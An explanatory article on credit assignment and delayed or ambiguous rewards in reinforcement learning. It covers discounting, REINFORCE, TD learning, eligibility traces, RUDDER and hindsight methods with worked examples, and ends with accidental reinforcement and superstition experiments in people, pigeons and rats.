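# Credit assignment and ambiguous rewards when feedback is delayed or depends on cues

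## What a reward tells a learner and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. No teacher shows it the correct action. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play Go and video games, to steer stratospheric balloons, and to improve the answers of language models. Animals learn from food and pain in a broadly similar way.

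*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions, or which parts of the learner, were responsible for a reward. The problem exists because the reward is only a number. A score of 10 doesn't show which action produced it, what a different action would have produced, or whether the same action will produce it again.

### The learning loop

Murphy (2024) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*. A learner, called an *agent*, observes the *state* of its environment, meaning the situation it is in. It picks an *action* by following its *policy*, a rule that usually gives each available action a probability. The action changes the state, the agent receives a reward, and the loop repeats. Murphy distinguishes the true state of the world from the internal state that the agent builds from its observations. Simpler treatments merge the two, which is fine unless the reward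 depends on something the agent cannot observe.

Suppose a warehouse robot is at a junction where it can turn left or right. The junction is the state, and the robot's initial policy gives each turn a probability of 50%. A right turn brings it straight to a small parcel, for a reward of 4. A left turn leads down a corridor to a large parcel worth 10, but the robot gets no reward for the turn or the next step, and receives the 10 on the step after that.

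The *return* is the total reward from a given moment onwards. Most researchers discount it by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left turn has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1, and the right turn has a return of 4. With a discount factor of 0.5, the left turn's return falls to 2.5, so the right turn is better. Whoever sets the discount factor therefore decides how much a late reward counts.

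*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the *value* of a state as the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. At the junction, this value is the average of 8.1 and 4, or 6.05. The *advantage* of an action is the return it leads to minus this value, which is +2.05 for the left turn and −2.05 for the right. The right turn has a negative advantage even though it earns a positive reward, because the robot's average return from the junction is higher than 4.

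If the robot learns a little and starts turning left 90% of the time, the value of the junction rises to 7.69, the advantage of turning left shrinks to 0.41, and the advantage of turning right falls to −3.69. The advantages change even though the warehouse hasn't, because they are measured against the junction's value, which depends on how often the robot turns each way.

### How a reward changes behaviour

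Policy-gradient methods turn these quantities into learning. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which in a neural network are the connection weights. A classic method of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent runs through a whole episode, the program computes the return that followed each step, and then it changes the parameters θ by this rule:

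θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took in state sₜ at step t. ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The return Gₜ sets how far to move them, and the learning rate α, a small positive number, scales the whole step. When the return is positive, the update makes the action more probable, in proportion to the reward that came afterwards. A negative return reverses the direction and makes the action less probable, a case that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) works through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens this to supervised learning in which the agent's own actions serve as the correct answers, weighted by how well they turned out.

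Suppose a single parameter controls the robot's preference for turning right. It starts at zero, which gives the 50% chance, and the learning rate is 0.1. The robot turns right and receives its reward of 4. The gradient term for this policy is 0.5, so the parameter rises by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5, or 0.2. This one accurate reward raises the probability of a right turn to about 55%, even though right is the worse turn.

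The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a reference level for the state, from the return before applying the update. If the baseline is the value of the junction, 6.05, then the right turn counts as −2.05 and its probability falls to about 47%. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same rule to language models, where the advantage is the return minus the baseline. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, on policy optimization, gives the intuition that an agent should "feel" neutral about getting what it expected.

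A baseline provides something to compare the reward with, but it doesn't show which action the reward was for. OpenAI points out that the simplest form of the policy gradient gives every action in an episode a push in proportion to the episode's total reward, including rewards that arrived before the action. That makes little sense, so a standard refinement, already included in the formula above, counts only the rewards that come afterwards. But many actions come before a reward without causing it. If the robot happened to beep on its way to the junction, then turned left and fetched the large parcel, the update makes both beeping and turning left more probable.

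This works because the mistaken pushes cancel over many episodes. Suppose the robot beeps 90% of the time and beeping doesn't affect the return. Each beep raises the preference for beeping by an amount proportional to 0.1, and each silence lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.9. Beeps are nine times as common as silences, so on average the preference stays the same. For the same reason, a baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the average direction of learning. It only makes individual updates less noisy.

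In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agency, gives the example of a company that has earned 100,000 in a quarter and does not know whether its chief executive deserves any of the credit. The company can pay the executive a fixed fraction of earnings every time. Some payments will reward bad decisions, but the errors should average out, leaving the right incentive. Demski suspects a drawback besides the extra noise, which is that the errors average out only if the learner faces the same situation many times. A program can do this by playing a million simulated games, but an animal or a company mostly cannot. "A reward strengthens whatever came before it" therefore describes a single update accurately but the long-run average poorly, and how much the difference matters depends on how many repetitions the learner gets.

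### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the credit assignment problem in 1961, and Pignatelli and colleagues find that later researchers still paraphrase him. His example was a game such as chess, where a vast number of internal decisions lead to a single win or loss and the learner has to distribute the credit among them. Minsky asked whether each of a million decisions could receive one millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only in machines whose parts are sufficiently independent of one another, and that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

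Minsky cited Friedberg's system as a cautionary case. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran each one, and used success to reinforce individual instructions in their particular positions. The system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding instructions one at a time misses what made the program work. He recommended breaking a task into subgoals and rewarding those, and training on a graded sequence of problems, each within reach of the methods the machine had already learned.

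Minsky's question contains two problems, which Waterman distinguished in 1970 and Sutton (1984) gave their current names in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Temporal* credit assignment means finding when the reward was earned, such as which of the forty moves won the game. If it was move 23, *structural* credit assignment means finding which of the learner's many components that produced that move should change. Tavakoli uses the same two subproblems in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*. When several agents share one reward, the learner's designer must also determine which agent earned it, a problem that Pignatelli and colleagues separate from the other two.

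A single reward value does not show which earlier actions were responsible for it (temporal credit assignment) or which components of the learner were (structural credit assignment). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reinforcement Learning* notes contrast this with supervised learning, where feedback arrives after each action and shows the error of individual components. In the REINFORCE rule, the gradient term handles structural credit assignment by specifying which way to move each parameter to make the action more probable. The return handles temporal credit assignment only crudely, because it credits everything that came earlier.

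Demski states the problem more generally. Someone doing a task uses a strategy made of interacting pieces and gets feedback on how well the task is going. Credit assignment is "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements." The pieces can be the weights of a neural network, a set of rules, or a set of people. Voters who judge a government on its record face this problem when they ask whether a rise in the minimum wage caused job losses. Courts face it when they apportion fault for an accident, and firms face it when they decide whom to promote.

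This definition is so broad that Demski also counts evolution and the updating of beliefs on evidence as credit assignment, and it isn't enough by itself to predict where things will go wrong. In all these cases, feedback concerns the whole, but the changes have to be made in the parts. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, ran into this problem in the 1970s with his classifier systems, programs built from many small rules that paid one another for services. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Demski recounts how parasites appeared in these systems. They were rules that contributed nothing themselves but grew rich because they were paid just for activating useful rules before a success.

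### Four questions a reward leaves open

A dog runs off in the park, ignores its owner for fifteen minutes, and then comes back. The owner scolds it, meaning to punish the running away. UC Davis' *Recall Training in Dogs* advises never punishing a dog for coming, even when it is very slow or has misbehaved beforehand. RSPCA Australia's *How can I teach my dog recall (to come when called)?* warns that a reprimand can make the dog less likely to come next time, and an earlier version gives the reason that the dog has learned its owner is angry when it returns. These sources offer practical advice, not experimental results, but the update rule would likewise make a robot in the dog's place less likely to return.

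A reward or punishment can follow several actions without showing which one it was for. Suppose a dog runs off, chases something, ignores several calls, then comes back and is scolded. The scolding follows all of these actions, but it follows the return most closely. Pignatelli and colleagues give a toy problem in which an agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it gets the reward. The later choices are closer in time to the reward but have no effect on it. Some learning methods assign credit to earlier actions using an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, which favours the most recent ones whether or not they contributed to the reward.

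Even a dog that knew it was being scolded for its return would have to know what the return was being compared with. Coming back after fifteen minutes is worse than coming at once but much better than not coming at all, and the owner is comparing it with coming at once. Demski observes that a learner gets feedback only for what it did, never for what it might have done, so it cannot tell from the reward which comparison is being made. UC Davis advises owners to avoid clipping on the lead directly after the dog comes, because this too can work as a punishment. The lead does not hurt, and is a loss only compared with running free. The comparison is harder still to work out when feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that an action is judged against the learner's present behaviour rather than a fixed standard.

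A reward can also leave open the *condition under which it holds*. A dog's owner might scold it only near a busy road, or only on workdays. The dog can hear a raised voice and might learn to treat it as a cue, a signal of whether a behaviour will be rewarded. But if the scolding depends on the owner's nine o'clock meeting, the dog has no access to that condition. In artificial systems, an engineer who knows the condition can write it down, for instance as a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the relevant history and selects the current reward rule.

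Even if the dog somehow had all of that right, the scolding would still fit several rules, including "come sooner", "do not come", "do not come while the voice is raised" and "wait out of reach until the shouting stops". These rules all fit what happened this afternoon, but they would lead the dog to behave differently tomorrow. Another scolding of the same kind would not help the dog tell which rule is right.

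*Reward ambiguity* occurs when the rewards a learner has received fit several accounts of what is being rewarded. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, since any finite series of rewards fits more than one rule, but it is often harmless because the rules lead to the same behaviour in practice. A worse case is *contradictory reinforcement*, in which rewards both strengthen and weaken the same behaviour in what the learner perceives as the same situation. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term.

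Contradictory reinforcement differs from the noise that averages out in a policy gradient. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 4 for turning right when the shelf is stocked and loses 4 when the shelf is bare, that each happens half the time, and that the robot's camera cannot see the shelf. The pushes on the policy cancel here too, but this time the robot loses useful information about when to turn right. The average reward for turning right is zero, which is correct across the two situations but wrong in each, and more trips will only make the robot's estimate of that average more precise. A dog that gets a biscuit for coming on Monday and a scolding for coming on Tuesday is in the same position, unless it can tell the two days apart.

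## How a late reward is spread over earlier actions

Many actions may come before a late reward, so a learning algorithm needs a rule for dividing the credit among them. The standard rules give each action a share based on how long before the reward it came, regardless of what the action did. Newer methods try to estimate whether each action changed the outcome.

Suppose an agent takes four actions and receives a single reward of 1 after the last one. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the agent's value estimate for each state starts at zero.

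### Waiting for the whole return

A *Monte Carlo* method waits until the episode is over. It then moves the estimate for each state towards the return that followed:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · (Gₜ − V(sₜ))

V(sₜ) is the estimated value of the state at step t. The returns from the fourth, third, second and first states are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. After one episode, the estimate for the first state has risen from 0 to 0.073. REINFORCE is also a Monte Carlo method, but it uses the return to change the policy directly. Without discounting, it would weight all four actions equally.

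This rule assumes nothing about how actions lead to rewards. If the first action did lead to the reward, it gets credit at once, but that credit also includes every other reward in the episode. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 a hundred steps later, and each step also gives +1 or −1 on a coin toss. The tosses add noise with a standard deviation of 10. Even an average over 100 such episodes is typically off by about 1, which is as large as the reward the agent has to detect.

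### Passing value back one step at a time

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, updates after every step. It compares the old estimate for a state with the reward that just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap is the TD error, δ:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · δₜ

In the first episode, the first three errors are zero because no reward has arrived and the estimates are all still zero. Only the fourth state's estimate changes, to 0.1. In the second episode, the third state leads to a state with an estimate of 0.1, so its own estimate rises to 0.009. Credit reaches the first state only in the fourth episode and raises its estimate to 0.00007, a thousandth of what the Monte Carlo method gave it in one episode.

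Updating from an existing estimate, which researchers call *bootstrapping*, reduces noise. The estimate combines many visits to a state, so random events far in the future have largely averaged out. But bootstrapping also introduces *bias*, because the estimate may be wrong, and early in training it usually is.

Delay worsens both the bias in TD learning and the noise in Monte Carlo estimates. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. They also show that the number of states whose Monte Carlo estimates become noisier can grow exponentially.

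### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces join the two approaches. The best-known algorithm, TD(λ), which Sutton published in 1988, keeps a number z(s) for every state. At each step it does three things:

1. It fades every trace: z(s) ← γλ · z(s).
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the current state: z(sₜ) ← z(sₜ) + 1.
3. It updates every state in proportion to its trace: V(s) ← V(s) + α · δₜ · z(s).

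The trace decay λ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.8, each step back multiplies the trace by 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. When the reward arrives in the example, the traces from the last state to the first are 1, 0.72, 0.52 and 0.37, and the single TD error of 1 updates all four states at once. The table compares how much credit each method gives after the first episode, before multiplying by the learning rate.

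| Step | Monte Carlo | One-step TD | Trace with λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.73 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo update. For values in between, the update is equivalent to aiming at a weighted average of targets, as Daley, Machado and White (2024) explain in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*. The first target uses one real reward and then an estimate, the second uses two real rewards and then an estimate, and so on. The target with n real rewards has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, so when λ is 0.8 the first three weights are 20%, 16% and 12.8%. Raising λ shifts weight from estimates, which may be biased, to real rewards, which are noisy.

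These updates change value estimates, but the same weights can apply to actions. An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, together with a value estimate, the critic. It estimates the advantage of an action by adding up the TD errors that follow it:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

This estimate replaces the return in the REINFORCE rule. In the first episode of the example, the four actions have estimated advantages of 0.37, 0.52, 0.72 and 1.

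### When only the first action mattered

Now suppose that only the first of the four actions earned the reward. The trace gives that action the least credit, 14% of the total, and gives the most, 38%, to the last action, which had no effect. In a chain of twenty actions, the first would have a weight of 0.002.

The agent can still recover if it has enough episodes. Suppose it has two possible first actions and picks each half the time. The good action always leads to the reward, the bad one never does, and the later states show which one the agent picked. The estimates for the next three states eventually settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 after the good action, and stay at 0 after the bad one. The estimate for the first state settles at 0.3645, which is half of 0.729 because the agent picks the good action half the time.

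The TD error is then 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.3645 = +0.3645 after the good action and −0.3645 after the bad one. At the other three steps the error is zero, even when the reward arrives, because the estimates already predict it. All the credit now goes to the first action, although λ has not changed. The trace weights only divide up TD errors, and once the critic is accurate, the error occurs at the step that changed the expected return.

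This correction fails if the later states look the same whichever action came first. Their estimates then settle at 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, and the first TD error is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.3645, which is zero, so one-step TD never distinguishes the good action from the bad one. The only nonzero error comes at the end and is +0.5 or −0.5. With a trace, 37% of that error reaches the first action, which moves it in the right direction by about 0.19. The later actions get larger updates, but these cancel over many episodes. The trace can therefore credit a choice that the later states no longer show, but it doesn't let the agent remember that choice and act on it.

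### Why recency works, and what discounting does to credit

Giving more credit to recent actions is called the *recency heuristic*. It is a reasonable guess about causes, but an engineer sometimes knows how long the reward is delayed. If a reward always comes five steps late, it would seem sensible for the trace to peak five steps back. Klopf, whose 1972 work inspired eligibility traces, described curves like this, which rise before they fall.

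Daley and colleagues show that learning can diverge after a change as simple as updating each state's estimate with the TD error from one step later instead of its own. Their counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both correct values are zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 40% chance of staying in the same state, the estimates move ever further from zero unless they start out equal.

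The estimates for the two states can move further apart because the process usually switches states, so the later error mostly belongs to the other state. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the high one receives the upward correction for the low one and rises further. With a learning rate of 1, each full round of expected updates widens the gap by about 21%.

They also prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, under standard conditions on the learning rate, as long as the weights never increase with the time between the state and the error, even if they don't fade smoothly. On a random walk through 19 states, stepped weights with a long tail gave lower errors than smoothly fading weights when the learning rate was large. So giving recent states more weight has a mathematical use in learning values, whether or not recent actions are the real causes of the reward.

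The discount factor also decides how far back credit reaches, even without a trace. In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, made this visible by grouping the terms of a discounted REINFORCE update by reward instead of by action:

Σₜ rₜ · Σₖ≤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Each reward rₜ is credited to every earlier action aₖ, with a weight that is multiplied by the discount factor γ for every step in between. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 50 steps before the reward gets 61% of it. With 0.9, it gets 0.5%. Meulemans and colleagues treat discounting as a way to reduce noise in problems where the real goal is the undiscounted total. The drawback is that distant actions get almost no credit.

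The discount factor sets both how much late rewards count and how far back credit goes. An engineer who lowers it to make learning less noisy may unintentionally change which behaviour is best. Lowering λ is safer in this respect because it reduces how far back each TD error is applied without changing the correct values.

### Redistributing the return

Time is only a stand-in for influence. Pignatelli and colleagues find that researchers measure an action's influence in several different ways.

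One method, RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a neural network with memory on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step. It then replaces the late reward with immediate rewards, each equal to the change in the prediction since the previous step.

In the four-action example, without discounting, a perfect predictor's output would go to 1 as soon as the agent took the good first action and stay there. That action would receive the whole reward, and the later actions would receive nothing. If the agent took the bad first action instead, every reward would be zero. The agent could compare the two first actions by averaging their immediate rewards.

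Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the idea with the example of someone who repairs pocket watches and wants to know whether one brand is worth repairing. The repair costs come first and the delivery costs later, and delivery may cost more because of bad weather or other factors unrelated to the brand. A model trained on past deliveries can separate out the effect of the weather. Once the repairer can add the brand's expected delivery cost to the repair cost, averaging over past repairs is enough to decide whether the brand is worth repairing.

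RUDDER keeps each episode's total reward the same. If the predictions miss part of the return, it adds the missing amount at the end. Redistribution therefore leaves the best policies unchanged even when the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor slows learning and can create spurious rewards during the episode.

The researchers tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks. In one, the agent makes twenty moves on a grid. Starting with up and then right loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other first two moves gain 50 immediately. Later moves don't affect the return. RUDDER learned significantly faster than TD methods with eligibility traces and than several forms of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent. The researchers describe the speedup as exponential.

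The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. A standard policy-gradient method had a higher final score with RUDDER in 29 games and without it in 23. The gains were considerable in four games that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the score arrives only at the end of the episode. They acknowledge that the predictor takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences, and may not help when rewards are prompt.

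*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods that redistribute returns more simply. One fits a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. Another, IRCR, gives every step an equal share, so it takes many episodes to distinguish the useful actions from the rest.

### Hindsight credit assignment

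A value function starts from an action and predicts what will follow. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse this. They start from an outcome and estimate which action the agent probably took on the way to it. They then compare that probability with how often the agent takes the action anyway:

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

The numerator is the probability that the agent chose action a in state s, given the later outcome. The ratio is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, below 1 if it made the outcome less likely, and exactly 1 if it had no effect.

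The robot that beeps 90% of the time to no effect shows the difference from REINFORCE. Among the episodes that end with a large parcel, it also beeped in 90%, so the ratio is 1. In this method, later rewards count towards an action's advantage in proportion to the ratio minus 1:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[ Σₖ≥₁ (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) − 1) · γᵏ · rₖ ]

The first two terms compare the action's expected immediate reward with the policy's average. The outcome here is the state sₖ reached k steps later. The bracket is zero for the beep, so the parcel doesn't change the preference for beeping. Under REINFORCE, the parcel leaves that preference unchanged only on average.

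In the four-action example, suppose the final state shows only whether the reward came. If the reward came, the agent must have taken the good first action, which it normally takes half the time. The good action's ratio is therefore 2, and its credit is +0.729, the discounted reward. The bad action has a ratio of 0 and gets −0.729, even though the agent did not take it in that episode. Half the episodes end in reward, so the average credits are +0.3645 and −0.3645, the same as the TD errors once the critic is accurate. The three irrelevant actions get no credit.

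The probabilities h are rarely known in advance. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) point out that learning them is a supervised task, in which a model predicts the action from the earlier and later states. They ask how a model can learn this efficiently from limited data. If a robot that beeps 90% of the time has fetched only ten large parcels, there is about a one in three chance that it beeped all ten times. A model that fits those ten episodes exactly will then estimate a ratio of 1.11 and credit the beep. So hindsight doesn't by itself prevent coincidences from earning credit, because the model can learn them from the data.

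Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on small diagnostic tasks, averaging over 100 runs. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, but the states in between looked the same whichever choice the agent had made. An actor-critic that bootstrapped from these states failed to learn, as the arithmetic above suggests. Monte Carlo returns worked, but noise in the intermediate rewards made them less effective. Conditioning on later states was the most robust. The researchers also tried conditioning on the total return, which did no better than the baseline in this task because the return included all the noise.

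### Asking whether the reward would have come anyway

A later state can contain too much information. For example, if the robot's display counts its beeps, the final state shows whether it beeped, so beeping appears to have been necessary to reach that exact state. The ratio is then no longer 1, which brings back the noise.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to its own distinct state, state-based hindsight is identical to REINFORCE. Real observations often nearly meet this condition. For example, two camera images taken after different actions will rarely match pixel for pixel.

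Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), uses the reward itself as the outcome, or learned features of the object that produced it. The quantity they estimate is the contribution coefficient:

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Here u is the rewarding outcome, and p(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took action a given that outcome. A positive coefficient means that the action makes the outcome more likely than the agent's usual behaviour does. They describe this as a way to ask whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had acted differently. Strictly, the coefficient compares the chances of success after different actions. A full counterfactual would also keep the chance events of that episode fixed, which they leave for later work.

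One test of COCOA uses a track where the agent can pick up a key on the first step, then collects apples of varying value, and then reaches a door. If it has the key, it can open the door and get a treasure. The apple rewards don't depend on the key. With 100 steps between key and door, and with exact coefficients, COCOA almost immediately learned to fetch the treasure. State-based hindsight did barely better than REINFORCE, because the state records whether the agent has the key, so the method also credited picking up the key for the apple rewards. COCOA kept its lead when it had to learn the coefficients with a neural network.

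When COCOA uses only the reward value as the outcome, it cannot distinguish between objects that give the same reward. This version did noticeably worse when the researchers gave the treasure the same reward as one kind of apple, while the version that used learned features still worked.

### When hindsight helps

COCOA applies hindsight only to future rewards and still uses the REINFORCE rule for the reward that comes immediately after an action. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, show that this immediate-reward term can ruin the estimate when every step has a noisy reward. Their method, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), applies the hindsight weighting to immediate rewards as well.

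A choice between two actions shows how R-HCA differs from REINFORCE and COCOA. The actions have average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the agent chooses the better action half the time and receives 3 after taking it, REINFORCE multiplies the whole 3 by the gradient term of 0.5, which gives an update of 1.5 towards that action. But a reward of 3 is almost as likely after the other action. The probability that it came from the better one is only 53%, so R-HCA gives an update of about 0.09. In a simulation of 1,000 choices, the variance of the updates was 0.11 for R-HCA and 5.99 for COCOA, which is the same as REINFORCE in this problem.

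Ramesh and colleagues prove that, given a perfect hindsight model, R-HCA never has higher variance than COCOA in one-step choices like this one or in tasks whose only reward comes at the end. In other tasks COCOA can have lower variance, as they show with a constructed example. This happens when the noise in its immediate-reward term tends to offset the noise in its estimate of future rewards.

Their first full experiment had 50 steps. Only the first action mattered, and it determined whether the final reward was −0.02 or +0.02. Every step before the last gave a random reward of either −0.08 or +0.12. The sum of these random rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.7, far larger than the final reward that the agent had to learn from. R-HCA learned fastest even though it had to learn its hindsight model at the same time. COCOA came second, ahead of the actor-critic methods.

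That task is extreme, so in a second experiment the researchers varied the delay and the noise independently. A fruit falls down a grid 40 rows high and 5 columns wide, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it, getting +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. To create a delay, the researchers froze the paddle after a set number of steps, between 4 and 40. To create noise, they gave a random reward at every intermediate step, plus or minus a fixed amount of either 0.5 or 1.5.

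With the larger noise and the paddle freezing after 4 steps, the actor-critic method failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well. When the agent could move the paddle for all 40 steps, the last useful action came just before the reward, and the actor-critic method became competitive. With the smaller noise, the actor-critic method was the best at nearly every delay. R-HCA performed about equally well in all these settings, so it gained little when the problem became easier. Its advantage depended on both a long delay and noisy rewards in between.

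The hindsight methods also did no better than the actor-critic method on two standard tasks with prompt feedback. In CartPole, where the agent earns a point for every step it keeps a pole balanced, R-HCA, COCOA and the actor-critic method all came close to the best possible score, and the actor-critic method got there slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft and receives frequent rewards that depend on the craft's speed, its tilt and whether its legs touch the ground. The actor-critic method learned faster on this task and scored far higher than any of the hindsight methods. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the model has difficulty identifying which action produced a reward when the reward depends on so many things at once.

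Hindsight models also become outdated as the agent learns. The probability that an action preceded an outcome depends on how often the agent takes that action, so every change in the policy changes what the model should predict. Researchers therefore usually train them only on the latest episodes, whereas many other methods can reuse old ones.

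## When a late reward strengthens the wrong action

In *accidental reinforcement*, a reward strengthens an action that came shortly before it but did not cause it. Eligibility traces make this mistake more likely because they give more credit to recent actions. Psychologists have tested how often animals and people make it, and what prevents it.

### Two buttons, one of which pays

In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons to press. One button gave rewards on a *variable-interval schedule*, in which a timer made a reward available after an unpredictable wait averaging 30 seconds, and the next press collected it. The other button never gave a reward, but many participants kept pressing it. They often pressed this button, switched to the first and got a reward straight away, so the reward closely followed both presses.

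In *Intermittent consequences and problem solving* (Heltzer and Vyse, 1994), college students pressed two buttons to earn points. Most of them said that the button that earned points worked only after a certain number of presses on the other one.

The schedule makes this an easy mistake. Suppose that points become available at random moments and remain available until the student collects them, and that the student presses a button once a second. A press on the working button has a 3.3% chance of earning a point if the previous press was also on that button. If the previous press was on the dead button, the chance is 6.4%. It is about twice as high only because two seconds have passed since the student last tried the working button, so a point has had longer to become available. Alternating between the buttons also slows the student down very little, earning a point every 31 seconds on average,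 compared with every 30.5 seconds for pressing only the working button.

Catania and Cutts then added a *changeover delay*, a minimum time between switching to another response and the next possible reward. After a press on the button that never produced rewards, the other button produced none until the delay had passed. This reduced or eliminated presses on the unrewarded button.

*Multiple Selectors in the Control of Simultaneously Emittable Responses* (Ledoux, 2010) describes the design in more detail. Some participants had no delay, some had it for the whole session, and others had it starting partway through. Those without a delay differed widely in how much they pressed the dead button. Some who had the delay from the start still developed complicated superstitions. The delay keeps a press on the dead button from coming immediately before a point, but a longer routine can still earn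 a point if it ends with enough presses on the working button.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, object that this interpretation assumes that rewards caused the extra presses. They suggest that the change in the rules may itself have affected behaviour. The objection has some merit, because a changeover delay does more than separate the dead button from the reward. It also makes students lose far more rewards by switching often, and a student who alternates every second will earn nothing if the delay is longer than a second. The useless presses could have stopped because of either the separation or the greater loss from switching.

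### What the changeover delay does, and what it costs

The delay came from research on pigeons. *Independence of concurrent responding maintained by interval schedules of reinforcement* (Catania, 1962) used it to prevent a peck on one key from coming just before a rewarded peck on another. Without the delay, rewards from one key could accidentally come to control pecking on the other.

Herrnstein faced a related problem in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency* (1961). He gave three pigeons two keys with independent timers, which together made food available about every 90 seconds. While a bird pecked at one key, food could become available at the other, so the first peck after a switch often produced food. Herrnstein treated switching as a behaviour separate from pecking either key, and argued that the food was reinforcing it.

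He therefore made food unavailable for 1.5 seconds after each switch. A bird needed at least two pecks on the new key to get food, one to start the delay and another after it ended. Switching again before then restarted the delay. With this rule, each key's share of the pecks stayed within about 8 percentage points of its share of the food. Without it, two birds switched so often that they gave only 50% and 56% of their pecks to a key that supplied about 66% of their food.

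A longer delay gives more protection but also postpones the reward for a sensible switch. If a pigeon leaves a poor key for a better one, food already waiting at the better key comes late, or not at all if the bird gives up too soon. Herrnstein thought a delay of more than 1.5 seconds might make pigeons favour the richer key by more than its share of the food.

Bosch (1983), in *Effects of the Changeover Delay on Interchangeover Responding in Concurrent Schedules*, reports that Pliskoff had found fewer switches with longer changeover delays, which suggested that the delay punishes switching. Bosch tested delays of one and two seconds on four rats that could use one lever to get food and another to switch between two equally good schedules. The delays made the rats switch less, and the two-second delay had the larger effect in three of the four. But Bosch found no evidence that the rats had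 been alternating superstitiously without the delay, and concluded that preventing such alternation did not justify using one. Four rats are too few to settle how common superstitious alternation is, but the result shows that a changeover delay can reduce switching even when there is no sign of it.

Sometimes a different schedule avoids the problem. *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (2024) used a single timer for both options in its pigeon experiment, and the first peck after the timer ran out determined which option the bird got. Staying away from a key no longer makes a peck on it more likely to be rewarded, so the birds have no incentive to keep switching and the experimenter doesn't need a changeover delay.

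### Skinner's pigeons

The best-known claim about accidental reinforcement comes from Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock delivered food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

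Skinner thought each bird tended to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared. That made it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food came, which strengthened the habit further. He found one-minute intervals much less effective and suggested that the many unrewarded repetitions in between weakened the behaviour. But a habit could last once it had formed, and one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after the food had stopped. When Skinner later extinguished the hopping again and restarted the timed feeding, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

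A policy-gradient learner can acquire a useless habit in a similar way. Updates to the probability of the robot's useless beeping cancel on average, but a run of them in one direction can bring that probability close to 0 or 1. The robot then rarely tries the alternative, so it may keep the habit for a long time.

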